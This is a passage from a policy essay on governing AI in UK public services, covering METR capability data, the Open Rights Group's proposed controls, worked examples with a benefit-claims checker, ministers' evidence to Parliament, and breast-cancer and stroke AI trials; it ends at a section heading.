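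On METR's original chart, the length of task that the leading models could complete, known as their time horizon, doubled every four months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Any one model's horizon is a rough estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

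A model that succeeds half the time is no use for deciding benefits. Performance in tests may also overstate performance at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. This supports Mackenzie-Gray Scott's warning, in the same part of the paper, that systems that do well in controlled settings can fail in the messier conditions of daily life.

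The METR results also show where models are still weak. METR's researchers included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America reports that its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America explains that developers have made the fastest progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and the model can learn from the result.

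This suggests sorting tasks first by how easily someone can check whether the output is right, rather than by variability. Calculating a state pension from forty years of patchy contribution records and advising whether to take a child into care are both varied, high-stakes tasks, and the TVRV matrix puts both in Q1. The pension calculation is complicated, but a second official can check it against the records and the law. The care advice is much harder to check because its consequences may take years to appear, and nobody will ever learn what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way. The evidence from 2026 gives a department some reason to try AI on pension calculations, with careful testing, but much less reason to trust it with advice on taking children into care.

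The department would still have to test the system it meant to buy, which may be much simpler than the ones METR evaluates. A fraud-scoring model could handle unusual cases badly even if another company's model can solve Olympiad problems.

Even if a public body had a system that handled varied work about as well as routine work, the rights axis would still apply, because a wrongly refused benefit harms the claimant just as much however capable the software is. The argument about automation bias would also still apply, and to more tasks. Officials would come to trust the system on unusual cases, where they have no standard answer to compare with its output, so Q1 would have the same problem that he identifies in Q2.

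His efficiency argument against AI in Q1 would be much weaker, because it assumes that officials would have to correct frequent errors, although trials would still have to show whether they saved time overall. His objection based on rights would need other support. He could use his argument that people are owed reasons by an official who can answer for the decision, which does not depend on how often the software is wrong. That argument is strong when the state is considering removing a child from her parents, but weaker for the pension, because an official can show the pensioner the calculation.

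The verdict on Q4 would change the most. If errors on varied, low-stakes tasks became rare, a council could use AI to summarise comments on a new park for the same reason it uses AI to send library reminders, without presenting the work as an experiment.

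## Five proposed controls on each AI system

The first five of Mackenzie-Gray Scott's eight proposals would create obligations for each AI system, from the plan to introduce it until the public body renews or scraps it. Sorting tasks by risk does not create these obligations by itself. He offers these five proposals for public debate and for inclusion in any future AI Bill, a general statute on AI. He outlines each in about a paragraph, so whoever drafted the statute would have to add much of the detail.

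The table lists them in the order in which a public body would meet them, although sunset clauses come second in the paper.

| Control | What it would require | When | Failure it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment impact assessment | Show that the system complies with data protection, equality and human rights law | Before use | A body launches an unlawful system without noticing |
| Use-case authorisation | Disclose the system's task and setting, and get approval for them | Before use, and before any new use | Function creep, where a body uses a system for purposes nobody approved |
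| Periodic algorithmic audit | Test the system against yardsticks set in advance, including legality | At intervals during use | The system gets worse, or breaks the law, and nobody checks |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Record errors, especially harmful ones | When the system goes wrong | Other offices repeat the mistake |
| Sunset clause | Get fresh approval for a high-risk system, or stop using it | After a fixed period | A bad system becomes too entrenched to remove |

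Mackenzie-Gray Scott rarely says who would do the work. He leaves open whether the provider or the deployer would write the impact assessment, and whether the department's own staff or an outside firm would carry out the audit. The deployer is the natural choice for most of the work because the Human Rights Act and the equality duty bind it directly, but it would need the provider's records and test results. The regulator he proposes could block a system or enforce an audit, but he mentions no fine for a department that ignores the rules and no compensation for the people it harms.

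The benefit-claims checker shows what the five controls would involve. It handles a million claims a year and gets 5,000 wrong. Suppose a department wants it to read bank statements and flag claimants whose savings are over the legal limit, with an official confirming each refusal.

### Assessing the checker before launch

Before the checker handled a real claim, the department would have to show that the checker complied with data protection law, equality law and any human rights the task affected. Those rights would include the right to respect for private life, because the checker reads people's bank statements, and the right to property, which courts have applied to welfare benefits.

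The law already requires some of this. Under the UK GDPR, a public body must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to put people at high risk, and judging the finances of a million claimants would almost certainly qualify. It must consult the ICO if a high risk remains that it cannot reduce, but it does not have to publish the assessment. The equality duty does not require a formal written assessment in England, though devolved bodies in Scotland and Wales generally must produce one. The Human Rights Act forbids breaches but sets no procedure for checking for them in advance.

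Jim Killock, executive director of the Open Rights Group, said in its press release that there are "no effective and coherent mandatory rules" to make these systems respect human rights. He is right that the rules lack coherence. Mandatory rules exist, but a department could follow all of them without producing a document showing outsiders how it reached its conclusion.

Canada comes closest to the proposal. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before it puts a system into production. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four impact levels. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the level determines which safeguards the department must adopt, and adopting them does not lower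 the level. A department therefore can't get a system treated as low-risk by promising that officials will review its output. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) also made a senior official, usually the assistant deputy minister who runs the programme, responsible for approving the assessment.

The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, which draws on interviews with officials and other users, describes assessments at agencies as different as the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Directive took effect in April 2019, and the Government of Canada still tells departments, in its *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026), to study it before they adopt AI. Departments can evidently assess their systems without giving up on AI, which partly answers the objection about delay. Canada's record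 doesn't show how many harmful systems the assessments have stopped. The official who approves an assessment usually wants the programme to go ahead.

That official's conflict of interest could turn assessments into box-ticking. Mackenzie-Gray Scott shares this worry and proposes publishing the assessments, so that outsiders can see how the department did them and comment. Publication helps only if an assessment makes statements that a reader could prove wrong. A department risks little by writing that "officials will review all outputs". If it instead wrote that, in a trial of 10,000 claims, officials got 0.9% wrong working alone and 0.3% wrong using the checker, an auditor could repeat the trial and might find different figures. A good assessment of the checker would give the error rates of the department's own staff and of the tool, and the share of the tool's errors that reviewers catch.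 It would also give these figures separately for people likely to fare badly, such as claimants with irregular earnings.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott does not say who would decide whether a risk is high. Dutch experience suggests that a department should not make that decision about its own systems. The Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch national audit office, reported that government bodies had rated 30 of their own AI systems as high-risk. It warned that they had an incentive to choose a lower rating to avoid the strict requirements of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. A British department would have the same incentive if only high-risk systems needed renewal.

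The AI Act reduces the temptation by listing high-risk uses in Annex III. The list includes judging who is eligible for public benefits, so the checker would normally count as high-risk whatever the department thought. A provider can still claim an exemption for a system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register these exempt systems in an EU database. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the European Parliament and the member states' governments refused, so providers must still register them.

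A British list with the same rule would settle more cases than the TVRV matrix, which has no thresholds. A list could become outdated as the technology changes, but the Commission reviewed the European one in May 2026 and saw no need for immediate changes, as the Future of Privacy Forum reports in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

The AI Act also requires public bodies to assess how a listed system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it, and to notify a national supervisor of the results. This is the nearest European equivalent to the ORG proposal, but the duty hasn't started, so its effects can't be judged yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, moved the start date for listed systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It mainly cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national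 authorities that would supervise the systems.

Systems already on the market by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The 2030 deadline appears in the paragraph about systems already on the market, so a new type of benefits checker launched in 2028 would probably have to comply at once. Cooley, however, lists 2030 as the deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems in general.

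If Parliament makes assessments compulsory before there are standards to assess against and staff to read the results, ministers will soon ask for a similar postponement.

Under the amended Act, a public body may refer to its data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, instead of answering the same question twice. The UK could sensibly do the same, since the checker would otherwise need several overlapping documents. But the department might then fill the human rights assessment with answers about data, such as how securely it stores bank statements, and fail to address the risk that a claimant wrongly loses the money for her rent.

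Small councils would find these controls hardest to resource. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection regulator, says public bodies are often among the most open about their algorithms, but smaller organisations more often lag behind. Once they have introduced a new technology, they have little capacity left to control it. The regulator asked the incoming Dutch government to invest in shared tools and in the supervisors who give guidance.

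Mackenzie-Gray Scott does not directly answer the objection about cost, but sharing the work would answer much of it. Suppose a full assessment takes 80 hours, with 65 spent on the product and 15 on local circumstances. A hundred councils assessing the same product separately would spend 8,000 hours. If one council or the regulator did the common part for all of them, the total would fall to 1,565 hours. Each council would still have to do the local part, because a product that works well in a London borough may work badly where many people have seasonal jobs.

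### Approving each use

Suppose the checker passes and the department starts using it. In its second year, the department's fraud team asks to use it to choose which claimants to investigate. Under use-case authorisation, approval would cover only a stated task in a stated setting. If either changed, the department would need a new assessment and a new approval before going ahead.

The example is realistic. The Public Law Project's *Around the world in AI regulation* describes how the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most benefits in Great Britain, may flag people for investigation because software judged them likely to commit fraud.

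A tool that does one task accurately may do badly at another. Suppose 1% of the million claims are fraudulent, and the checker flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 2% of the honest ones. It would flag 8,000 fraudulent claims and 19,800 honest ones, so about seven in ten of the people investigated would have done nothing wrong.

Data protection law prevents some function creep, because a body that collects personal data for one purpose must not use it for an incompatible one. But the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats detecting crime as compatible in most cases, so the fraud team would probably get the bank statements. The rule also covers only the data, not the software. If the department ran the same model on a different set of records, it might have to write another data protection assessment but would not normally need anyone's approval.

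The ORG proposal has two gaps of its own, because only a new task or setting would trigger reapproval. First, on a literal reading, the department could stop having an official confirm each refusal without seeking reapproval, since the checker would still be doing the same task in the same setting. *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public*, Open Rights Group's response to the bill that became the 2025 Act, warned that life-changing decisions about welfare could happen without human review. The authorisation should therefore also state what the official does.

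The other gap is that the supplier could replace the model behind the checker, which would completely change its errors without changing its task. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers this case. A department that significantly modifies a system must verify that the new version complies, which in practice means updating the assessment. Security patches and a move to a different host don't count as significant.

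Suppliers may update a generative model several times a year, and fully assessing every update would leave departments using old versions with known faults during each assessment. It would be quicker to run each new version on a stored set of past claims and repeat the full assessment only if the results got worse for some group.

Authorisation would also put each approved use on record, as the Dutch algorithm register is meant to do. The register held 675 entries on 1 January 2025, according to the Dutch government, and supervisors and academics increasingly consult it. But members of parliament complained that ministries were filling it too slowly, and the ministries promised that by the end of 2025 they would register the high-risk AI systems they were using. In a later letter, the government acknowledged that the lower house had also specifically asked for the registration of algorithms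 that select people or cases by risk. The fraud team's version of the checker would be one of these algorithms.

Dutch ministers have mostly relied on encouragement to get AI systems registered, with poor results. Members of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, cited a national audit office finding that only 5% of high-risk systems were on the register. The senators may have misread the figure, because 5% of the 30 systems that officials had rated high-risk would be one and a half systems. The 5% probably refers to all the AI systems the auditors counted. On either reading, most of the systems were missing from the register. The UK's register is also voluntary for councils and police forces, so a legal duty would probably add far more entries than more guidance would.

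The senators also doubted whether citizens could find the register. Its main readers may always be journalists, lawyers and regulators, who can act on behalf of people who never look at it.

### Auditing the checker while it runs

A trial before launch can't show how the checker will perform after two years, when claimants' circumstances have changed and reviewers have grown used to trusting it. Mackenzie-Gray Scott wants periodic audits against criteria set in advance, including legality. He doesn't say how often the audits should happen, who should do them or what result would count as a failure.

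Several British bodies could already examine the checker, but none has to test each system at regular intervals. The ICO can order an audit of how an organisation handles personal data, the EHRC can assess compliance with the equality duty, and the National Audit Office can ask whether the department got value for money.

The department could measure how many errors its reviewers miss by slipping claims with known errors into their queue. The auditors would also need to choose their sample of real claims carefully. Of the million claims, 20,000 come from people with irregular earnings, so a random sample of 5,000 would include only about 100 of them. If the checker got 2% of these claims wrong, four times its average, the auditors would expect to find two errors and would have a 13% chance of finding none. If they instead drew 2,000 claims from this group, they would almost certainly notice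 the problem, because they would expect about 40 errors, compared with 10 at the average rate.

The Netherlands has some experience of outside audits of government algorithms. The Algemene Rekenkamer, the national audit office, announced that its yearly examination of central government for 2025 would include the algorithms used by customs and the police. In an earlier examination, it found inadequate control over who could see the data in six of the nine algorithms it examined, according to a motion in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. A citizen could not have discovered this from a letter refusing a benefit, so the case supports Mackenzie-Gray Scott's argument that institutions should look for faults themselves.

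But nine algorithms is a small number. If each of the UK's roughly 1,500 public contracts for AI produced one system that needed an audit every three years, auditors would have to complete about 500 a year. It would be better to audit the high-risk systems thoroughly and only a random selection of the rest.

Canada offers a partial model for choosing the auditors. Outside experts review its higher-impact systems before launch, and a guide from the Government of Canada (2025) sets out the process and roles to make reviews more consistent and robust. However, the department commissions the review, so a reviewer who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. If a British regulator chose the auditor and billed the department, the auditor would have less reason to please the department.

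Suppliers will object that audits expose trade secrets, and officials will say that publishing the checker's rules would help people cheat. Mackenzie-Gray Scott accepts that some details may have to stay private, but he thinks disclosure is generally in the public interest. He suggests that independent reviewers could examine sensitive material in closed-door proceedings.

This is a good answer about auditors, because an auditor with a duty of confidentiality can inspect the code without passing it to a competitor. The department can then publish how many claims the auditor tested, how many the checker got wrong and which groups did worst, and none of this would help anyone hide savings. But he does not say who decides what stays secret. If the department or the supplier decides, it can conceal embarrassing results along with sensitive ones, so the regulator should decide and publish its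 reasons.

Closed proceedings are much less suitable when a claimant challenges a refusal in her own case. Mackenzie-Gray Scott also wants audits to provide evidence for judicial review, with technical experts to help judges understand it. If the judge saw an audit but the claimant did not, the claimant could not dispute its conclusions. A statute should allow closed hearings for general oversight, but if a department relies on an audit against a claimant, it should have to show her the relevant part.

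### Reporting errors

The checker could go badly wrong between audits. The fifth proposal would make it mandatory to report cases in which an AI system had not worked as intended and had caused errors, particularly harmful ones. The reports would go into a public register so that councils could learn from each other's mistakes.

UK law has no general duty of this kind. An organisation must usually tell the ICO within 72 hours about a personal data breach that puts people at risk, but a breach means a failure of security, such as a leak or an accidental deletion. The rule doesn't cover a checker that wrongly refuses a thousand people but keeps their bank statements secure.

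The proposal's wording leaves unclear which errors must be reported. If a tool with a 0.5% error rate gets 5,000 claims wrong, the department might say the tool is working as intended and report nothing. Or it might have to report all 5,000, about 20 each working day, and nobody would read them. Allison Gardner's foreword gives more useful examples: the denial of legal entitlements, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Even with these examples, the proposal needs a rule for routine errors. The department could report totals every month, and immediately report any fault that affected many people or fell mainly on one group.

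A register could also make the better-run office look worse, because officials can only report errors they notice. If the checker made 5,000 errors in each of two offices, reviewers who caught 80% of them could report 4,000, while reviewers who caught 20% could report only 1,000. The second office would harm four times as many people, because its reviewers would miss 4,000 errors rather than 1,000.

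To correct for this, the register should also include decisions reversed on appeal and estimates from the planted-error tests. These tests are especially important because appeals depend on claimants noticing mistakes. Regulators would also have to avoid treating a high number of reports as proof of bad management, or honest departments would learn to report less.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act also requires incident reporting. The provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning about them. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists the aims as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, enabling quick action and building public trust. A report can lead to an investigation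 and corrective measures, as Latham & Watkins explain in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The ORG proposal includes no such follow-up and would create a record without saying who had to act on it.

The European duty has no results yet either. It will apply to listed systems such as the checker from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank. The Commission's draft guidance covers difficult points, including how to judge whether the AI system caused the harm and when a provider counts as knowing about it. When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress in summer 2026, the Commission had not published the final version and several countries had not appointed supervisors.

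The EU puts the main duty on the provider. With the checker, the department would usually hear of a wrong refusal first, so a British rule should require the department to report it and the provider to investigate. The provider should also have to warn its other customers, whose copies may have the same fault.

### Renewing or withdrawing the checker

At the end of the approved period, the department would have to apply again or switch the checker off. Mackenzie-Gray Scott would let Parliament and regulators impose this sunset clause on systems that pose a high risk to human rights. The renewal would take account of updates and bugs, effects on society and changes in the law. He expects the consequences of losing approval to encourage providers and deployers to keep their systems lawful and effective.

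UK public bodies generally need no permission to use an AI system, so no general rule makes that permission expire. British law does set time limits on some other powers, such as warrants to intercept someone's communications, which normally lapse after six months unless the authorities renew them. Canada has a milder rule for AI. Departments must review and update their published assessments on a schedule, but a late review does not automatically stop the system.

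The Open Rights Group does not specify how long an approval should last. With 1,000 to 4,000 wrong decisions reaching claimants each year, a three-year approval would let through 3,000 to 12,000 before the department had to justify the checker again. Annual renewal would reduce that to 1,000 to 4,000 but require three times as many reviews. A reasonable compromise would be a one-year first approval, because the department knows least about the checker's behaviour at the start, followed by longer approvals if the audits go well. The regulator could still intervene early if incident reports revealed a serious fault.

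A more serious difficulty is that the department may be unable to manage without the checker. Suppose each official works 220 days a year and can review 40 claims a day with the checker but only 20 without it. To process a million claims, the department would need about 114 officials with the checker and 227 without it. If it had let the other 113 go, a refusal to renew the checker's approval would leave half the claimants waiting for their money. Few regulators would insist on that, and the supplier would know it. The sunset clause would be credible only if the department had a plan for doing the work another way, and the regulator should ask to see that plan before the first approval.

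If the department had that plan, it could base its decision on evidence from the other controls. Suppose the first assessment found that officials working alone would get 2,000 of the million claims wrong. If the audit shows that alert reviewers let only 1,000 wrong decisions through, there is a good case for renewal. If it shows that inattentive reviewers let 4,000 through, the department should withdraw the checker or use it differently.

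For example, it could send the 20,000 claims from people with irregular earnings straight to officials. If half the checker's errors fell on that group, wrong decisions would drop from 4,000 to about 2,040, even with inattentive reviewers. Officials working alone would make about as many errors, and the checker would still handle 98% of the claims.

Withdrawing the checker would not help the people already refused by mistake. There could be 12,000 of them after three years with inattentive reviewers, and none of the five proposals requires the department to reopen their cases. Unless a statute added that duty, each person would still have to discover the mistake and challenge it alone.

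## The government's case for rapid adoption under existing law

Ministers think that public bodies already have enough legal duties when they use AI, and that delay harms the people who rely on public services. Narayan, then a junior minister, gave the fullest account of this position on 25 February 2026, as the last witness in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry. The committee's uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), records his evidence.

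### Rules about harms, not about a technology

Narayan argued that the state regulates best when it can name a specific harm. The law already forbids discrimination and the misuse of personal data, and he saw no legal difference between causing these harms with an AI model and with linear regression, a much older statistical method. He relied on data protection law, the Human Rights Act and, when a public body uses the system, the public sector equality duty. Baroness Lloyd of Effra argued similarly in a written answer of 9 March that the UK already complies with its human rights obligations, partly through the Human Rights Act (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology*, 2026).

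Two of the scandals that campaigners cite most often support this argument. Horizon involved ordinary accounting software and the 2020 A-level results involved a statistical formula, so a law limited to AI might have missed both. Such a law could also encourage a housing department to rank applicants with a crude spreadsheet instead of a more accurate model, because nobody would have to assess the spreadsheet.

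Narayan also thought that a government looking for particular harms could act quickly, and gave online safety as an example. Ministers found that some chatbots might fall outside the Online Safety Act because their users neither talk to each other nor search the live internet, so they asked Parliament for powers to close the gap. They had also made developers criminally liable over models that can produce child sexual abuse material.

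He also worried that offenders would automate faster than regulators, and pointed to a new fund to help regulators build expertise in AI. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that some regulators had supported this view three weeks earlier, telling MPs that legal powers alone could not deal with the harms. If a regulator has powers but too few engineers to use them, a new statute will not help much unless money comes with it.

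Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked why the government had loosened the rules on automated decision-making in 2025. Narayan replied that the government had kept the safeguards that mattered most, such as the right to contest a decision. He thought it would be a mistake for an Act to list where a new technology could and could not be used.

His position had shifted a little by July. Hyphen's *Artificial intelligence needs to be one of Burnham’s biggest priorities* (2026) reports that he told the *Financial Times* the government rejected "tech boosterism" and would regulate "material risks" to jobs and national security. Those risks don't obviously include a council deciding wrongly about someone's housing.

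### Where the committee pressed him

Chakrabarti asked whether a public or private body had to meet any conditions, such as an impact assessment, before it used an AI system. Narayan had no single answer for all the regimes. This was a missed opportunity, because data protection law does require an assessment of high-risk processing.

She then asked which regulators could block a system before launch. He cited the conditions on automated decision-making, but accepted that most regulators check compliance only after release. Three regulators had told the committee that none of them could approve or refuse a new AI product.

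Chakrabarti contrasted this with medicines, which need approval before sale, but Narayan thought AI was more like the internet. He added that few countries could match the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models before their release and helps developers reduce the risks. But the institute works with the large developers, so it would not normally test a small company's tool for scoring benefit claims.

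The longest argument was with Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee and attended as a guest. In 2023 her committee's predecessor had asked the government to work out where existing regulation failed to cover AI. Onwurah asked whether it had done so, and Narayan said he had not seen any single analysis of the gaps. He described the work on online safety, and when Onwurah asked for another example he cited routine reviews and conversations with campaign groups. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had looked for gaps.

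The case for regulating specific harms depends on somebody looking for them. Bereaved parents brought the dangers of online content to ministers' attention, but a claimant who doesn't know that software flagged her can't alert them to it.

Onwurah also asked who was responsible for ethical standards when departments used AI, for example to analyse benefit claims. Narayan said each department was responsible, while the Government Digital Service, which sets technical standards for the civil service, shared good practice. He didn't know what powers the service had to enforce those standards and offered to write to her.

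Lord Murray of Blidworth, a Conservative peer, asked about people whom AI had already harmed. Narayan listed the routes they could use: the courts, the ICO and, for online harms, the regulator Ofcom. Murray asked whether these could cope if AI caused harm on a massive scale, and suggested that the light on the minister's dashboard was "blinking yellow rather than green". Narayan didn't dispute this and said the government needed to watch the question closely.

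Murray then raised an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had used to look for benefit fraud. Campaign groups had revealed that it produced discriminatory results, and Murray asked what the government had since changed in its procurement. Narayan said departments must properly enforce their standard contracts and the equality duty, but named no change. He couldn't remember whether the tool was an AI model or a linear regression, though by his own argument this should make no difference.

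Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked what would happen to a public service if its AI system turned out to be unlawful. Narayan supposed that the department would move to another system while the regulator took enforcement action. Swayne said that a back-up should already exist, and Narayan agreed entirely. A department would need a similar plan before a sunset clause could work.

Several of these gaps reflect how the government had divided responsibility for AI between ministers. Narayan told the committee that he was "definitely not responsible for public service deployment of AI", which was the job of another minister, Ian Murray. He promised written answers on the Digital Service's powers, the DWP case and how the four safeguards for automated decisions are monitored. Since July, Narayan's own job has included public sector adoption, so such questions now fall to him.

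### The adoption programme

The programme began with the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government. Its 50 recommendations covered computing power, data, skills and public services. For public services, Clifford recommended a method called "scan, pilot, scale":

- **Scan:** officials look for new AI tools that could meet a public need.
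- **Pilot:** they build or buy a small version quickly and measure how well it works.
- **Scale:** they spread the successful tools across the public sector and drop the rest.

A hospital trust, for example, might try software that drafts discharge letters on two wards. If patients got their letters sooner and doctors found few mistakes, other hospitals would adopt it. This method addresses a failure of government, which often runs promising trials that go no further. It also provides a safeguard, because a tool should spread only after it has worked in a trial.

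How well a pilot works as a safeguard depends on what it measures. A benefits tool could pass a pilot that measures only speed, even if it does badly on claimants with irregular earnings. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, one witness complained that the plan was ambitious about adoption but did little to reduce risks and never mentioned human rights.

By January 2026 the government counted 38 of the 50 actions as complete, but that count doesn't show how many services improved. A month later Narayan himself was dissatisfied with progress and wanted the government to use AI "much further, much faster". Liz Kendall, who had been technology secretary under Starmer, was still unhappy in November. She wrote in *Prepare or decline* (2026) that AI had not so far been a top priority for government.

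Later announcements funded the programme. On 31 August, HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) announced the opening of the first four contests under a scheme to buy research and development from British start-ups. In one, companies will build systems that automate work, co-ordinate care and support decisions in the NHS. The government may pay them in advance, because small firms often lack the cash to compete for public contracts. The contests are for technology that has been developed beyond the laboratory but not yet proven in use, so they are a form of pilot.

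The Chancellor, John Healey, announced a larger AI package on 24 October, worth more than £600 million according to Koopman (2026), in *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists faster public services among its aims, but most of the money is for security:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Detecting and countering biological threats | £165 million |
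| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield, which will use AI in cyber defence | £60 million |
| Investment in British AI companies through the Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million |

The first four items total £415 million. They support Healey's claim that the government takes the dangers of AI seriously, but they address attacks and powerful new models, not mistakes that departments make about citizens.

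Four days later, in his Budget speech, Healey announced a review of productivity and AI in the NHS "so staff can spend time with patients, not admin". Pye (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reports that the review is part of a "digital overhaul" of government that is also meant to reduce spending.

### What Burnham has said

Burnham is not generally enthusiastic about light regulation. In his speech to the Labour conference on 29 September, published in full in *We will believe again* (Self, 2026), he listed deregulation, austerity and privatisation among Britain's wrong turns over 40 years. On AI, he has been most concerned with the most powerful models. That month he told the United Nations that Britain wanted to broker "a single set of global principles and standards" for them, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

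Burnham went further on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, made up of Commons committee chairs. Byrne (2026) quotes his remarks in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham called AI a force for good and expected it to bring huge gains within a decade in areas including health research and productivity. He also quoted a warning from the AI Security Institute that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it.

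The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the four guardrails he wants other countries to accept:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the wrong hands.

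Two of Burnham's proposals closely resemble what ORG wants from public bodies. He would have a developer in California report its incidents and admit independent experts, while a British department has no general duty to do either. He could reply that a model nobody can control is far more dangerous than a faulty benefits system, but that would only justify making the developer's rules stricter than the department's, not exempting the department altogether.

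The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services such as energy and water report serious attacks within 24 hours. But after an attack on the DWP, which Burnham suspected AI tools had enabled, the government promised only to review whether its own services should come under the new rules.

### Why ministers want to move fast

Ministers' main argument for adopting AI quickly is that staff spend too much time on routine work. In *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, she said AI would free people from red tape and repetitive tasks, though she admitted that some jobs were at risk. If a nurse spends two hours of a shift typing notes, software that halves this gives her another hour with patients. This example does not show whether such savings appear in practice or what they are worth in pounds.

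Old computer systems add to the delays. A government review in January 2025 estimated that 28% of central government's systems were outdated "legacy" technology. Staff often copy information between systems by hand, and AI can do some of that work. But old systems also make AI harder to install, because the records it needs may be incomplete or stored in a form that other software can't read.

The most persuasive argument for rapid adoption is that it can reduce backlogs. If the department with a million benefit claims had enough officials to handle them all only with the checker's help, switching it off would leave half a million people waiting. Keeping it on would lead to 4,000 wrong decisions, even if reviewers were inattentive. A family can lose its home because of a long wait for money, just as it can because of a wrong refusal, but no incident register would record the wait as an error.

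People also make inconsistent decisions. Claimants who challenge a refusal of Personal Independence Payment, the main disability benefit, at a tribunal hearing win more often than they lose. This shows that officials make many bad decisions without AI, though not that most refusals are wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A tool that treated similar claims alike would be an improvement, provided that it wasn't consistently wrong.

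These arguments support using good tools soon, but they don't help a department identify which tools are good. The harm from assessing a tool first depends on how long the assessment takes. Delaying the checker by a month would add about 42,000 claimants to the queue, and if a new regulator took a year to assess it, 500,000 would join. Anyone who wants compulsory assessments therefore needs to explain how the regulator would keep to a deadline.

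### Measured benefits for patients

Mackenzie-Gray Scott sees few signs that public-sector AI will bring people meaningful benefits. Breast cancer screening is good evidence against this view. The MASAI trial randomly divided about 106,000 women in Sweden's public screening programme into two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's scan. In the other group, software scored every scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, then two radiologists read the riskiest scans and one read the rest.

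| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI and did 44% fewer readings. Finding more isn't always good for patients, because some small cancers would never have caused harm. So the researchers also counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, many of which are aggressive, and the result with AI was no worse. At these rates, a programme that screened a million women a year would find about 1,400 more cancers, so a year's needless delay would be serious.

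The trial took place in Sweden with experienced radiologists, and the results might differ for another population or product. In February 2025 the British government announced its own trial, EDITH, which will involve nearly 700,000 women.

There is also evidence from stroke care in England, though it is weaker. Some patients need a thrombectomy, an operation to remove a clot from the brain, and every minute of delay damages more of the brain. Software can read a patient's brain scan at once and help doctors decide whom to send to a specialist centre. In a study of the records of more than 450,000 stroke patients, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, the share who had the operation rose from 2.3% to 4.6% in hospitals that took part in an evaluation of the software, and from 1.6% to 2.6% in other hospitals.

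The rate was rising everywhere, so the software can't explain the whole increase. The difference between the two rises is 1.3 percentage points, or about 13 more operations per 1,000 patients. Some of that difference may also have other causes, because nobody assigned the hospitals at random and those that wanted to expand the treatment may have been keener to join.

Both examples support the government's case for adoption more than its case for relying on existing law. Software that helps to diagnose patients counts as a medical device, so the manufacturer must show that it meets safety and performance standards before selling it. An outside body must confirm this for riskier devices. AI's best results in public services therefore come from a field with the kind of prior approval that Chakrabarti asked about. The approval evidently didn't prevent those results, though it didn't cause them.

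They are also fairly easy cases to measure. A biopsy shows whether a woman has cancer, and researchers can count operations. It is harder to establish whether a social worker should have visited a family. The government's best-known trials of AI office assistants measured the time staff saved, which may or may not improve the service the public receives.

### What Microsoft and Meta told the committee

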